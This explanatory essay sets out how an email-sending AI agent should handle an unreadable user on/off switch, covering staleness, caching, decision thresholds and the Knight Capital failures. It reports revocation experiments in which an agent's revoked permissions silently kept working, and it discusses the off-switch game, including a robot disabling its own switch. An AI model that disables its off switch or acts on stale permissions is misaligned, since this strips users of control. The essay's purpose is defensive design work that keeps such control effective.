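# What a message-sending agent should do when it cannot read its on/off switch

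## What the switch is, and the two errors an agent can make

A message-sending agent is a program that writes emails, texts or chat messages and sends them in a person's name. The person can usually turn it off. But the on/off setting is often on a different computer from the agent, so the agent has to look it up, and lookups sometimes fail. The agent then has a message ready to send but cannot check whether its user currently wants it to send anything.

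Suppose a user named Mira has an assistant that answers her email. It sends up to six messages a minute when her inbox is busy. A remote server stores her on/off setting, and the assistant checks it every 30 seconds. Mira turns the assistant off about once every ten days, perhaps because a negotiation has become delicate and she wants to write to everyone herself. One afternoon, the assistant is about to send a reply to a client when the check times out. The previous check, 30 seconds earlier, returned "on". The assistant must now decide whether to send the reply.

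Assistants like Mira's exist. In August 2026, Anthropic let its AI model Claude send mail from a user's Gmail account. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before each send by default. In Auto mode, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the message as risky, though the check can miss some risky messages. Users can turn the Gmail connection on or off from the chat window. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* collected reactions to the launch, including one user's complaint that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next".

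Newer agents also work while their users are away. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet* describes an Anthropic agent that runs on a virtual machine in the cloud and keeps working when the user's phone and laptop are off. The device on which someone presses "off" can then be far from the machine that sends the messages, and the setting has to be transmitted between them. Duet at least shows its user a message before sending it. Other agents ask for approval less often, which makes the switch more important. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, and that Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones.

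### The switch, the reading and the two errors

The switch is the on/off control that a user sets to allow or forbid the agent to send messages. Engineers also call it the enable signal. A reading is the value the agent gets when it checks the switch, together with the time when that value was true. The time is included because the switch can change a second after the agent checks it. A reading is stale once it is old enough that the switch may have changed since.

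The switch is unreadable when the lookup returns an error, nothing, or nonsense, or when it times out. In Mira's case, the assistant can't read the switch, and its last reading, 30 seconds ago, was "on". The switch still has a definite position. Mira knows what she set, and the server probably holds the right value, but the assistant can't get it.

An agent can make two errors. It makes a wrong send when it sends a message while the user has it turned off, and a wrong silence when it withholds a message while the user has it turned on. Both definitions depend only on what the agent did and whether the switch was on at that moment. A clumsy reply that goes out while Mira has the assistant on is therefore not a wrong send. If she turned the assistant off five seconds before the reply left, it is a wrong send, however good the assistant's reasons for thinking the switch was on.

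People object to both errors. The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, lets several agents sort his inbox but rejects every reply they draft, partly because he wants to know what they would tell people in his name and what they might commit him to. A wrong send speaks in the name of someone who has already said no, and may commit them to something. Siegler also predicts a new excuse for unanswered mail: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." That excuse describes a missed alert rather than a withheld reply, but the person waiting for an answer could hardly tell the difference. Which error is the greater risk depends on the message and on how likely Mira is to have changed the switch since the last reading.

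### Four things the assistant can do

With the switch unreadable, the assistant has four possible responses.

- It can fail closed, which means sending nothing while it cannot read the switch. Mira would see her outgoing mail stop for as long as the fault lasts.
- It can fail open, which means going on sending. Mira would notice nothing if she had left the switch on, and would find replies going out against her instructions if she had turned it off.
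- It can hold the last value, which means going on obeying the most recent successful reading. Mira would see the assistant behave as it did before the fault, whatever she has done to the switch in the meantime.
- It can defer, which means keeping the message unsent and deciding once it can read the switch again. Mira would see the reply go out late, or find it still unsent if she had turned the assistant off.

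On the afternoon in question, these four policies produce only two outcomes. Failing open and holding the last value both send the reply, because the last reading was "on", and the other two don't send it. Failing open and holding the last value would differ if the last reading had been "off". Suppose Mira had turned the assistant off at nine in the morning, the assistant had read "off" ever since, and the server failed at three. An assistant that holds the last value would stay quiet, but one that fails open would start answering her mail again, six hours after she told it to stop.

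Failing closed and deferring differ at the end of the fault. The deferring assistant still has the reply and can send it if the switch turns out to be on, while one that merely fails closed may have thrown the reply away. (Software libraries differ in which of the four they ship as the default, and some programmers have picked one without knowing it.)

None of the four avoids both errors. During the fault, the assistant cannot tell whether Mira left the switch on or has just turned it off, so it must act the same way in either case. It errs if it sends after she has turned it off, or withholds when she has left it on. Deferring is often the best option available, but if Mira had the assistant on, a deferred reply is a wrong silence for as long as the fault lasts. A reply at four is of little use to a client who needed one by noon.

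Holding the last value is still tempting because the switch rarely changes. In Mira's case, a lookup every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, or 28,800 in the ten days or so between one turning-off and the next, and almost every reading repeats the one before it. An engineer who watched the assistant for a week might well conclude that the last reading is as good as a new one, and would be wrong only in the few moments when the switch has just changed, which are the moments it exists for.

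### Why "fail safe" does not settle it

The usual advice in engineering is to build systems that fail safe. This is good advice, but it leaves open which state is the safe one.

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines two ways for a system to fail. A system that *fails safe* stops in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property or life, though the failure may compromise security. A system that *fails secure* keeps its secure state, though the failure may damage something. The difficulty is that a design can meet either definition and violate the other.

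Locks are the standard illustration of the two ways to fail. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that a fail safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks in a power cut, whereas a fail secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. Which one is right depends on the door. iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure* (2012) records that the 2024 edition of the International Building Code, a model code, requires fail safe electrified stairwell locks to unlock when their power fails, so that people can leave the stairwell and look for another exit. A bank vault should stay locked in a power cut. NIH's *Fail safe vs. fail secure electronic locksets* (2020) notes that some high-security doors may stay electrically locked, even from the inside, until someone scans a credential.

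The textbook contrast is therefore between a fire door, which should unlock when the power fails, and a vault, which should stay locked. This is roughly right, but fire doors are more complicated. A stairwell door has to let people back onto a floor and also hold back fire. The lock that releases it must be fail safe, but any electric strike (the powered catch in the frame) on a fire-rated door must be fail secure, so the installer cannot use a strike to provide the release. iDigHardware points out that most electrified locks restrict only the way in. In a power cut, the outside of such a door stays locked and the inside handle still works. The safe state of a single door during an outage therefore depends on who is trying to get through and in which direction.

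Mira's assistant sends mail in her name. An hour of silence hurts nobody if it mostly declines sales calls, but might hurt someone badly if it confirms appointments for a clinic, so the designer can't tell what "fail safe" means without knowing what the assistant is used for. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue of security requirements under which a system must fail to a known state, but each organisation chooses that state according to its own needs. Someone has to make that choice for Mira's assistant before the server breaks.

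The words "open" and "closed" have opposite meanings in software and electrical circuits. An agent that fails open keeps sending, and one that fails closed stops. In a circuit, current flows when the switch is closed and stops when it is open. *What's the difference between fail safe and fail secure*, a help page from the security company Alarm.com, says that a fail secure lock uses a "normally open" circuit. When the circuit is open, no power reaches the lock and the door stays locked. An electrician who hears that the assistant "fails open" could reasonably think that it stops working. The terms for valves match those for software, since a closed valve lets nothing through. In a specification for readers from different trades, "sends nothing when it cannot read the switch" is longer but harder to misread.

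### The rule from 1975

Computer security has a firmer tradition than engineering at large, and it tends to favour failing closed. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists failing open in its public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-636*, covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available to them. MITRE says this typically happens because designers want the product to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. The company behind Mira's assistant would have a similar incentive, because users complain about an assistant that stops at every brief server fault, and few of them would notice one that carries on.

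MITRE's references include *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. One of its eight design principles is fail-safe defaults, which means basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A system built this way refuses access unless specific conditions are met, so a missing permission results in refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Saltzer had given an earlier version in a 1974 paper on Multics, a time-sharing operating system. He argued there that designers of a large system will always give some objects too little thought, and that refusing access to those objects is the better default.

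The 1975 paper also argues that mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission than in a list of exclusions. A faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse people it should admit, and they soon notice, while a faulty exclusion list tends to let in people it should refuse, which may never be discovered in ordinary use.

"Safe" in the name of this principle means what NIST now calls "secure." Saltzer and Schroeder could assume that denying access was the safe state because they were protecting stored information from people with no right to it.

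Some of this applies directly to Mira. Suppose one version of her assistant sends only if the reading is "on", and another sends unless the reading is "off". They behave identically while the server works. If the lookup times out or returns an error, a blank or garbage, the first withholds the reply and the second sends it. Under the principle, the first version is right. The assistant should also withhold mail for a new user who has no setting on the server yet, because no permission is on record.

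The rest carries over less well. Mira gave her permission and the server presumably still has it, but the assistant can't fetch it, so it isn't missing in the sense that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. Their argument about noticing mistakes is also weaker here. Someone who can't open a file complains, but nobody complains about a reply that the assistant held back, because the client never knew it existed and Mira may think it was sent. A reply sent by mistake leaves a copy in her sent mail and may well get an answer. Unless the assistant tells her that it has stopped, wrongly holding back a reply could easily go undetected for longer than wrongly sending one.

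In an access control system, refusing access may inconvenience one person to protect another person's secrets. Here Mira is on both sides, because the rule that protects her from unwanted mail also means her client hears nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings, not absolute rules, and that a design which broke one deserved a careful second look.

The 1975 paper is even more cautious about old readings, though it doesn't ban their use. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, and they required the system to update remembered results whenever the permission changes. The assistant's 30-second-old "on" is one such result, and it can't be updated while the server is out of reach.

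## How a reading of the switch fails or goes out of date

When Mira taps "off", her phone can show the new setting at once. The change reaches the assistant later, after passing through several other computers. Each one adds some delay and can fail.

### From the tap to the assistant

The phone sends the tap to the server, which writes "off" into its main database. Large services usually keep copies of that database on other machines, and the copies take a moment to update. Many services also use a cache, a store of recent answers that reduces database queries. A cache near the assistant keeps returning "on" until its stored answer expires. The assistant checks the switch only at intervals, which engineers call polling, and between checks it relies on the last answer in its memory.

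The internet company Cloudflare recommends KV, its store for small pieces of data, for user preferences among other things. Cloudflare's *How KV works* warns that a change made in one place may take "up to 60 seconds or more" to appear elsewhere, because caches there keep the old value until it times out. The default lifetime is 60 seconds, which developers can now shorten to 30.

Polling intervals vary more. Broadcom's *App Control* describes a security program on company computers that contacts its server every 30 seconds to 10 minutes when neither has anything new to send. Trellix's security software checks for a new configuration file every 15 minutes by default, and customers can set the interval anywhere from a minute to a day.

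Suppose a store like Cloudflare's holds Mira's setting and her assistant polls it every 30 seconds. The longest delay in normal operation is then roughly as follows.

| Step | Longest ordinary delay |
|---|---|
| Phone to server | 1 second |
| Main database to its copies | 1 second |
| Old answer expires from the cache | 60 seconds |
| Assistant's next poll | 30 seconds |
| The lookup itself | 1 second |
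| **Total** | **93 seconds** |

The one-second entries are guesses for a good connection. At six messages a minute, the assistant could send about nine replies after Mira turned it off. The average delay would be about half the worst case, since most taps come partway through the cache's and the assistant's cycles. A 30-second cache lifetime would cut the worst case to 63 seconds and about six replies. Keeping the 60-second cache but polling every 15 minutes would raise it to 16 minutes and about 96 replies.

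None of these totals is a guaranteed maximum. Cloudflare's wording includes "or more", a database copy can fall minutes behind under load, and a phone in a tunnel can't send the tap until it reconnects. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping research jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a caching layer.

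### What the assistant receives when a lookup goes wrong

The delays above occur when everything works. When something breaks, what the assistant receives depends on the fault.

- **Timeout.** No answer arrives within the time limit. The server may be overloaded or dead, or the network may have lost the question or the answer.
- **Refused access.** The server replies promptly that the assistant may not read the setting. Often the assistant's credentials have expired. But Mira may also have disconnected the assistant from her account, and then the refusal amounts to an "off".
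- **Missing key.** The server is working but has no entry under the name the assistant asked for. Mira may be a new user, or a programmer may have renamed the setting.
- **Malformed value.** The assistant gets an answer that is neither "on" nor "off", such as a blank or an error page. Some bad values slip through. In several programming languages any non-empty text counts as true, so a careless test can take the word "false" for "on".
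- **Restart with no earlier reading.** The assistant has just started, its memory is empty, and its first lookup fails. It can't hold the last value because it has none.
- **Lagging copy.** A copy of the database has stopped receiving updates. It returns "on" as quickly as ever, with no sign of trouble.
- **Severed network.** The assistant can't reach the server at all. The lookup times out or fails at once with a network error. The assistant may still be able to reach the mail service by another route, in which case it can send messages but can't check whether it should.

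The lagging copy is the hardest to deal with because the lookup succeeds. The assistant gets an out-of-date reading and has no reason to doubt it, so it never applies the policy its designer chose for an unreadable switch.

Handling the other cases separately in the code also helps, because retrying may fix a timeout but will not create a missing key. Cloudflare's caches add a further problem because they also store the result that a key does not exist. Suppose the server creates a key only when Mira turns the assistant off, and the assistant treats a missing key as permission to send. For a minute or so after she first turns it off, the cache may still report that the key is missing, in which case the assistant will keep sending messages.

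### Why silence is ambiguous

After a timeout, the assistant would like to know whether the server is slow or dead. It can't find out by waiting.

Chandra and Toueg's classic 1996 paper, *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studies asynchronous systems, in which there is no limit on how long a message or a step of computation may take. An answer that hasn't arrived after an hour may still arrive in the next second. Earlier researchers had proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement among machines in such a system if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg traced that result to the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from one that is only "very slow".

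Chandra and Toueg's solution was to work with failure detectors that make mistakes. Each machine keeps a list of the machines it suspects of having crashed. In the version they sketch, every machine regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. If a machine's message doesn't arrive in time, the others add that machine to their lists. If the message arrives later, they remove the machine and allow it more time in future. A good detector needs completeness, meaning that it eventually suspects every machine that has crashed, and some degree of accuracy, which limits how often it suspects working ones. The time limit may repeatedly prove too short in a truly asynchronous system, but they argued that in many practical systems it eventually becomes long enough.

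The time limit for Mira's assistant is a compromise. Suppose the server normally answers in a fifth of a second and the assistant waits two seconds. If the server takes three seconds on a busy afternoon, the assistant wrongly treats it as crashed. A four-second limit would avoid that mistake, but the assistant would then take four seconds to notice a real crash.

Chandra and Toueg built their algorithms so that a bad failure detector could stall them but not make them reach a wrong result. An assistant designed the same way would treat a timeout as a reason to wait, never as evidence that the switch is on.

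Even a perfect failure detector would not show Mira's assistant whether the switch had changed, because it detects only faults in the server. If the server crashed at three o'clock, it could not record a tap at five past, and Mira's phone would probably show an error. If only the link between the server and the assistant broke, the server would record the tap and her phone would show "off". The assistant would get no answer in either case, but in the second Mira would have good reason to think it had stopped.

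Her phone can run into the same ambiguity. If her tap times out, the server may or may not have recorded it. The phone can send "off" again, since turning the assistant off twice does no harm, but repeating other actions can. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a purchase that times out but may already have gone through, so a retry could buy a second item. The survey recommends keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation behind it until the outcome is clear. Mira's assistant should do the same when an email times out, because a retry could send her client a second copy.

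### Detecting a stale reading

The assistant can work out a reading's age from the time recorded with it, which is often earlier than the time the answer arrived. If a cache has held an answer for 50 seconds, the reading is already 50 seconds old when the assistant receives it, and stamping it with the current time would make it look new. A careful assistant adds the age reported by the cache to the time since it sent its question, because the setting could change while the answer is on its way.

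A tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, fetches settings for programs and keeps a local copy. Each time the program runs, the tool checks how long ago it last retrieved the settings and asks for an update if the polling interval has passed.

A cached value with no timestamp is dangerous because it can hide an outage. Suppose the server fails at 3:00 and the assistant checks a local cache before each reply. The cache returns "on" at 3:01, at 6:00, and again the next morning. Every lookup succeeds, so the assistant never detects that it can't read the switch itself.

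A program can use old or unsuitable data without detecting the problem. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes an example at Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm. Knight ran a disaster recovery test with test data one weekend in October 2011. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate automated price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC noted that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

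An age check also needs a reliable clock. Computers sometimes adjust their ordinary clocks, and people can change them by hand. If the clock goes back an hour just after a reading, the reading's timestamp will be in the future, and a simple age check may accept it for more than an hour. Programmers therefore measure intervals with a monotonic clock, a counter that nobody can set back. But this counter usually starts again when the machine restarts, so a timestamp saved before a restart can't be used to work out the reading's age afterwards. On some systems it also stops while the machine sleeps, so when a laptop wakes in the morning, last night's "on" could appear to be only ten seconds old.

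Version numbers handle readings that arrive in the wrong order. The server numbers each change to Mira's setting in order, and the assistant rejects any reading with a lower number than the highest it has seen. Once the assistant has seen her "off" as number 42, it won't turn back on if a lagging copy still returns the "on" numbered 41.

Researchers use version checks in permission systems for AI agents too. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which ordinary software, separate from the language model, checks the policy version, the action's destination and other details before the action goes ahead. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests recording which version of a permission authorised each action and checking whether the user has since revoked that permission.

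A version number reveals an outdated reading only if the assistant has already seen a higher number. If it has never received version 42, only the reading's age can suggest that version 41 is out of date. The assistant should also save the highest number it has seen to disk. Otherwise a restart will erase that number, and the assistant can then accept an old "on" from a lagging copy of the switch.

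### Why an acknowledgement does not prove that the agent has stopped

The server could send a change in the switch to the assistant and wait for an acknowledgement, which is usually faster than waiting for the assistant to poll. However, receiving the acknowledgement does not necessarily mean that the assistant has stopped.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested that conclusion. Revocation means withdrawing a permission already given, as Mira does when she taps "off". In their setting, an agent reaches its tools through gateways, programs that allow or refuse each request and keep their own copies of the agent's permissions. A central server sends news of a revocation to receivers, and each receiver passes it on to its gateways. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

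- **C0:** the central server records the revocation.
- **C1:** the sender places a signed notice in a durable queue.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
- **C4:** every gateway concerned starts refusing requests and issues a receipt.
- **C5:** no forbidden action takes effect through any of those gateways during a set observation period.

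They count a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages between C0 and C4 show progress but don't show that anything has stopped.

The main experiment used 16 rented cloud machines. Eight were gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server) and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the requests and a program that caused the fault. Receiver A served four gateways and receiver B the other four. In each phase, Liu and colleagues logged a real session out of Keycloak, which revoked the permission, and then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call tried either to create a file or to add a row to a database. They checked the files and the database directly to see which calls had taken effect, rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

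To create the fault, the researchers blocked only the connection from receiver B to its gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the calls could still reach the gateways and the services behind them. Receiver B acknowledged and stored every notice, but the revocation never reached its four gateways. They let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. Receiver A's gateways refused the other 113. All eight gateways refused every call when delivery worked normally, and again after the researchers removed the block. The results were the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of 16 machines.

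The figure of 112 out of 225, or 49.78%, reflects the experiment's layout, in which receiver B served half of the gateways. It does not estimate how often such a fault occurs in practice. As expected, gateways that had not received the notice accepted the calls. The more useful finding is that the sender received no indication of the problem. In a smaller test of the same fault, Keycloak marked the acknowledged notice as delivered, so it had nothing left to resend.

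Liu and colleagues then tried a live agent, which could react to refusals. They ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public set of tool-using tasks, with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, revocation with normal delivery, and revocation with the fault. The revocation came just after the agent's first tool call. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls, but the gateways refused them all and nothing changed. With the fault, it made 344 more calls. All of them got through, and 145 changes to files and databases followed.

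The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the agent tended to give up after a refusal and carry on after a success. Three of the 20 runs with normal delivery and two of the 20 with the fault ended before the agent made another call. The agent also completed only 4 of the 60 runs correctly. These runs are weak evidence of how much damage a stale permission does in ordinary use, and a more capable agent might have done more damage. But they show that the fault affects an agent choosing its own actions as well as a fixed list of calls.

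The paper also proves that no way of reading the delivery records could fix this. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3, even though every gateway receives the first and refuses all calls, while one gateway misses the second and lets a call through. A program that sees only those records must give the same verdict on both, so it either wrongly reports that the second is complete or fails to confirm the first. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from the gateways and from the services behind them. Otherwise it needs a further assumption, such as a guaranteed delivery time or gateways that stop by themselves when they lose contact, as they would if their permission expired without renewal.

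Even receipts from all the gateways may not be enough to show that a revocation is complete. In a check of eight scenarios, only one of which was a completed revocation, a rule that relied on the receiver's stored notice wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that relied on gateway receipts wrongly passed five. Requiring C5 as well removed the errors. Liu and colleagues don't count this as an independent test, because they had already used the same scenarios to test their own program for applying the full rule.

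When Mira's phone shows "off", it may mean only that the server has recorded her tap (C0). An acknowledgement from the machine that runs the assistant would be stronger evidence, but the process writing her emails might still have the old setting in memory. Even if the assistant confirms that it has read "off", a reply it had already queued might still go out.

Sending changes directly can still work much better than polling. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways and blocked the direct path to a fifth of them. Polling a log every ten seconds let through about 51 calls per gateway after the revocation. Direct notices, combined with a way for gateways to catch up from one another and from a log, let through fewer than one. This took about eight messages per gateway, compared with six for polling. When the researchers blocked half of the paths, the number rose to 9.5, which exceeded the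 limit they had set in advance, so they counted the combined method as a failure in that case.

### A current setting read by old code

Knight Capital's much larger loss came ten months after the episode with the test data. This time the setting was up to date, but one machine interpreted it with old code. The account comes from the same SEC order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

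In July 2012, Knight was preparing its order-sending software for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to orders, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. The new code was supposed to replace the Power Peg code, so that "yes" would activate the new function instead. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked.

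On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old Power Peg function. Power Peg used to count the shares it bought or sold and stop when it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the counting step elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

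Knight's staff had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once the trouble started, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

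The eighth server had the current flag value but interpreted it incorrectly, so checking the flag's age or version number would not have caught the error. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

A small change to Mira's assistant could cause the same kind of error. Suppose its makers store "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, then add a "drafts only" setting and store it as 2. A machine still running the old code might treat anything other than 0 as "on" and send the replies that Mira wanted to review. Accepting only 1 as "on" would prevent that mistake. If the makers changed the meaning of 1 itself, they would need to store a format number with the setting, and the old code would need a rule to treat the switch as unreadable when it doesn't recognise that number.

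## Weighing a wrong send against a wrong silence

When a lookup fails, Mira's assistant has to guess whether she still has it turned on. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm each error would do.

### How sure the assistant must be

Let p be the probability that the switch is on, given everything the assistant knows. Let B be the loss from a wrong silence and C the loss from a wrong send, both measured in the same unit, such as dollars.

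If the assistant sends the reply, it errs only if the switch is off, which has probability 1 − p. Its expected loss, meaning the average over many such decisions, is (1 − p)C. If it drops the reply, it errs only if the switch is on, and its expected loss is pB. Sending is better when (1 − p)C is smaller than pB, which rearranges to:

p > C/(B + C)

Only the ratio of C to B matters. If the two errors are equally bad, the assistant should send whenever the switch is more likely to be on than off. If a wrong send is 20 times as bad as a wrong silence, the probability p that the switch is on must exceed 20/21, or about 0.952. Always failing closed amounts to setting C so high that only certainty would justify sending.

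### How long to trust an "on" reading

The assistant can estimate p from the age of its last reading. Suppose users turn it off at an average rate r, are equally likely to do so at any moment, and rarely turn it back on. The probability that an "on" reading is still correct after time t is then exp(−rt). Mira turns her assistant off about once every ten days, so r is 0.1 per day, and a day-old "on" reading has about a 90% chance of still being correct.

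The assistant should stop trusting the reading when exp(−rt) falls to C/(B + C). Solving for t gives the longest age at which it should still send:

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + B/C)

Here are the results for three messages that Mira's assistant might send, with guesses for the costs.

| Message | Cost of a wrong send | p must exceed | Trust an "on" reading for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a medical appointment | One-fifth of B | 0.167 | 18 days |
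| Routine reply to a client | 20 times B | 0.952 | 11.7 hours |
| Offer in a delicate negotiation | 1,000 times B | 0.999 | 14 minutes |

When C is much larger than B, the trust period is roughly the average time between switch-offs divided by the ratio of C to B. Ten days contain 28,800 intervals of 30 seconds. The assistant had a reading 30 seconds old on the afternoon when Mira's lookup timed out, so it should have sent the reply unless a wrong send was about 28,800 times as bad as a wrong silence. This supports holding the last value for a limited time, which differs from one message to another.

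The 18-day figure is unrealistic because Mira would probably have turned the assistant off and on again by then. If she leaves it off for a day on average each time, p never drops below about 0.91, the share of the time she has it on, no matter how old the reading is. The trust period for a routine reply then rises from 11.7 hours to about 16 hours, the one for the offer hardly changes, and an "on" reading never becomes too old for the appointment reminder.

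A more serious problem is that the formula judges one message at a time. Suppose the assistant trusts its last "on" reading for the full 11.7 hours and sends six routine replies a minute, or about 4,200 in all. There is a 1 in 21 chance that Mira turns it off during those hours. If she does, it sends about 2,100 replies against her wishes, on average. Averaged over all such outages, that is about 100 wrong sends per outage. Even if each does 20 times the harm of a dropped reply, together they do less harm than dropping every reply. Many users would still refuse a 1 in 21 chance of 2,100 unwanted emails in their name. If the harm grows faster than the number of messages, the assistant also needs a limit on how many it may send before it reads the switch again.

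### A failed lookup as evidence

So far p has depended only on the reading's age. But a failed lookup is also evidence about the switch, because Mira can cause the failure by turning the assistant off, for example by disconnecting it from her account.

Suppose the last "on" is about 2.4 hours old, which makes p 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 that the switch is on. Suppose also that a lookup is ten times as likely to fail when the switch is off as when it is on. By Bayes' rule, a failed lookup divides the odds by ten, to 9.9 to 1, which lowers p to about 0.91. A routine reply needs a p of 0.952, so the assistant should send it before the failure but withhold it afterwards. The failure has the same effect as multiplying C by ten, and it cuts the trust period for a routine reply from 11.7 hours to 72 minutes.

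The factor of ten is an assumption, and the right value depends on the fault. A server crash that affects every user is no evidence about Mira, so the factor is 1 and p does not change. If the server refuses access for Mira's account alone, the factor may be far above ten. The company that runs the assistant can often tell these cases apart by checking whether other users' lookups are also failing.

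The length of a failure also matters. Suppose ordinary faults make one lookup in 10,000 fail, and one in 100 of those faults lasts ten minutes or more. Suppose also that one in 20 of Mira's switch-offs is a disconnection, after which every lookup fails. If the first failed lookup comes 30 seconds after an "on" reading, the chance at that point that she has disconnected the assistant is under 2%. If lookups are still failing ten minutes later, the chance is about 63%, because most ordinary faults would have cleared by then. Based on the reading's age alone, p would have been 0.999.

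### When waiting beats both

The assistant can also defer the reply, which does no harm if the switch turns out to be off. If it turns out to be on, the reply goes out late, at a loss of L. The expected losses are (1 − p)C for sending, pB for dropping and pL for deferring.

With p at 0.99, B at 1 and C at 20, sending has an expected loss of 0.2, dropping 0.99 and deferring 0.99 × L. Deferring is best when L is below about 0.2, meaning the delay removes less than about a fifth of the reply's value. Deferring beats dropping whenever a late reply is better than none.

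L depends on how long the fault lasts, which the assistant doesn't know when it decides. Suppose a reply loses its value steadily over ten hours. With p at 0.99, deferring is better than sending if the assistant expects to wait less than about two hours. With a reading only 30 seconds old, a wrong send is so unlikely that the limit falls to about 25 seconds, enough for a few retries. A deferred message also needs an expiry time, because the reply has no value after ten hours.

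### The off-switch game

An assistant that waits to read the switch is waiting for Mira's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine gains by leaving such a decision to a person. The paper is about whether a robot would disable its own off switch, but the mathematics also applies to an assistant with no wish to avoid being turned off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if U isn't negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot believes U could be positive or negative.

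They also calculated how much the robot gains by waiting. The gain is the smaller of the expected harm it avoids compared with acting and the expected benefit it keeps compared with switching off. For Mira's assistant these are (1 − p)C and pB, or 0.2 and 0.99 in the example above. The gain is therefore 0.2, and waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss from it, pL, is less than that. In the original game waiting causes no loss, so it is never worse than acting or switching off.

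The result depends on the human's choice being connected to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person pressing the switch with a bolt of lightning that disables the robot at random. If chance decides whether the robot is disabled, waiting is never better than the better of acting and stopping. A timeout caused by a fault unrelated to Mira is like the lightning. The assistant gets no benefit from her judgement if it treats the timeout as an "off", but it does if it waits until it can read her setting.

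People also make mistakes. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the gain from waiting as:

σ² × S − |μ| × K

S is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, so it is high when her decisions follow her interests closely. K is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is better when the robot is unsure and the human is reliable. The paper's example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Mira could be fairly careless and still be worth asking. If p is 0.99, the losses from a wrong send and a wrong silence are the same as before, and asking her has no downside, then asking is better than sending at once as long as she gives the wrong answer less than about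 one time in six.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Other assumptions remain. The original game has a single round, and the human is the robot's only source of information about U. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the game also assumes a machine that is already trying to serve the human's interests, which is an unsolved problem.

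#### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are as follows:

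| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of zero. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. The assistant then risks only a small loss with the older code, and when it asks, the user can infer that it has the newer code.

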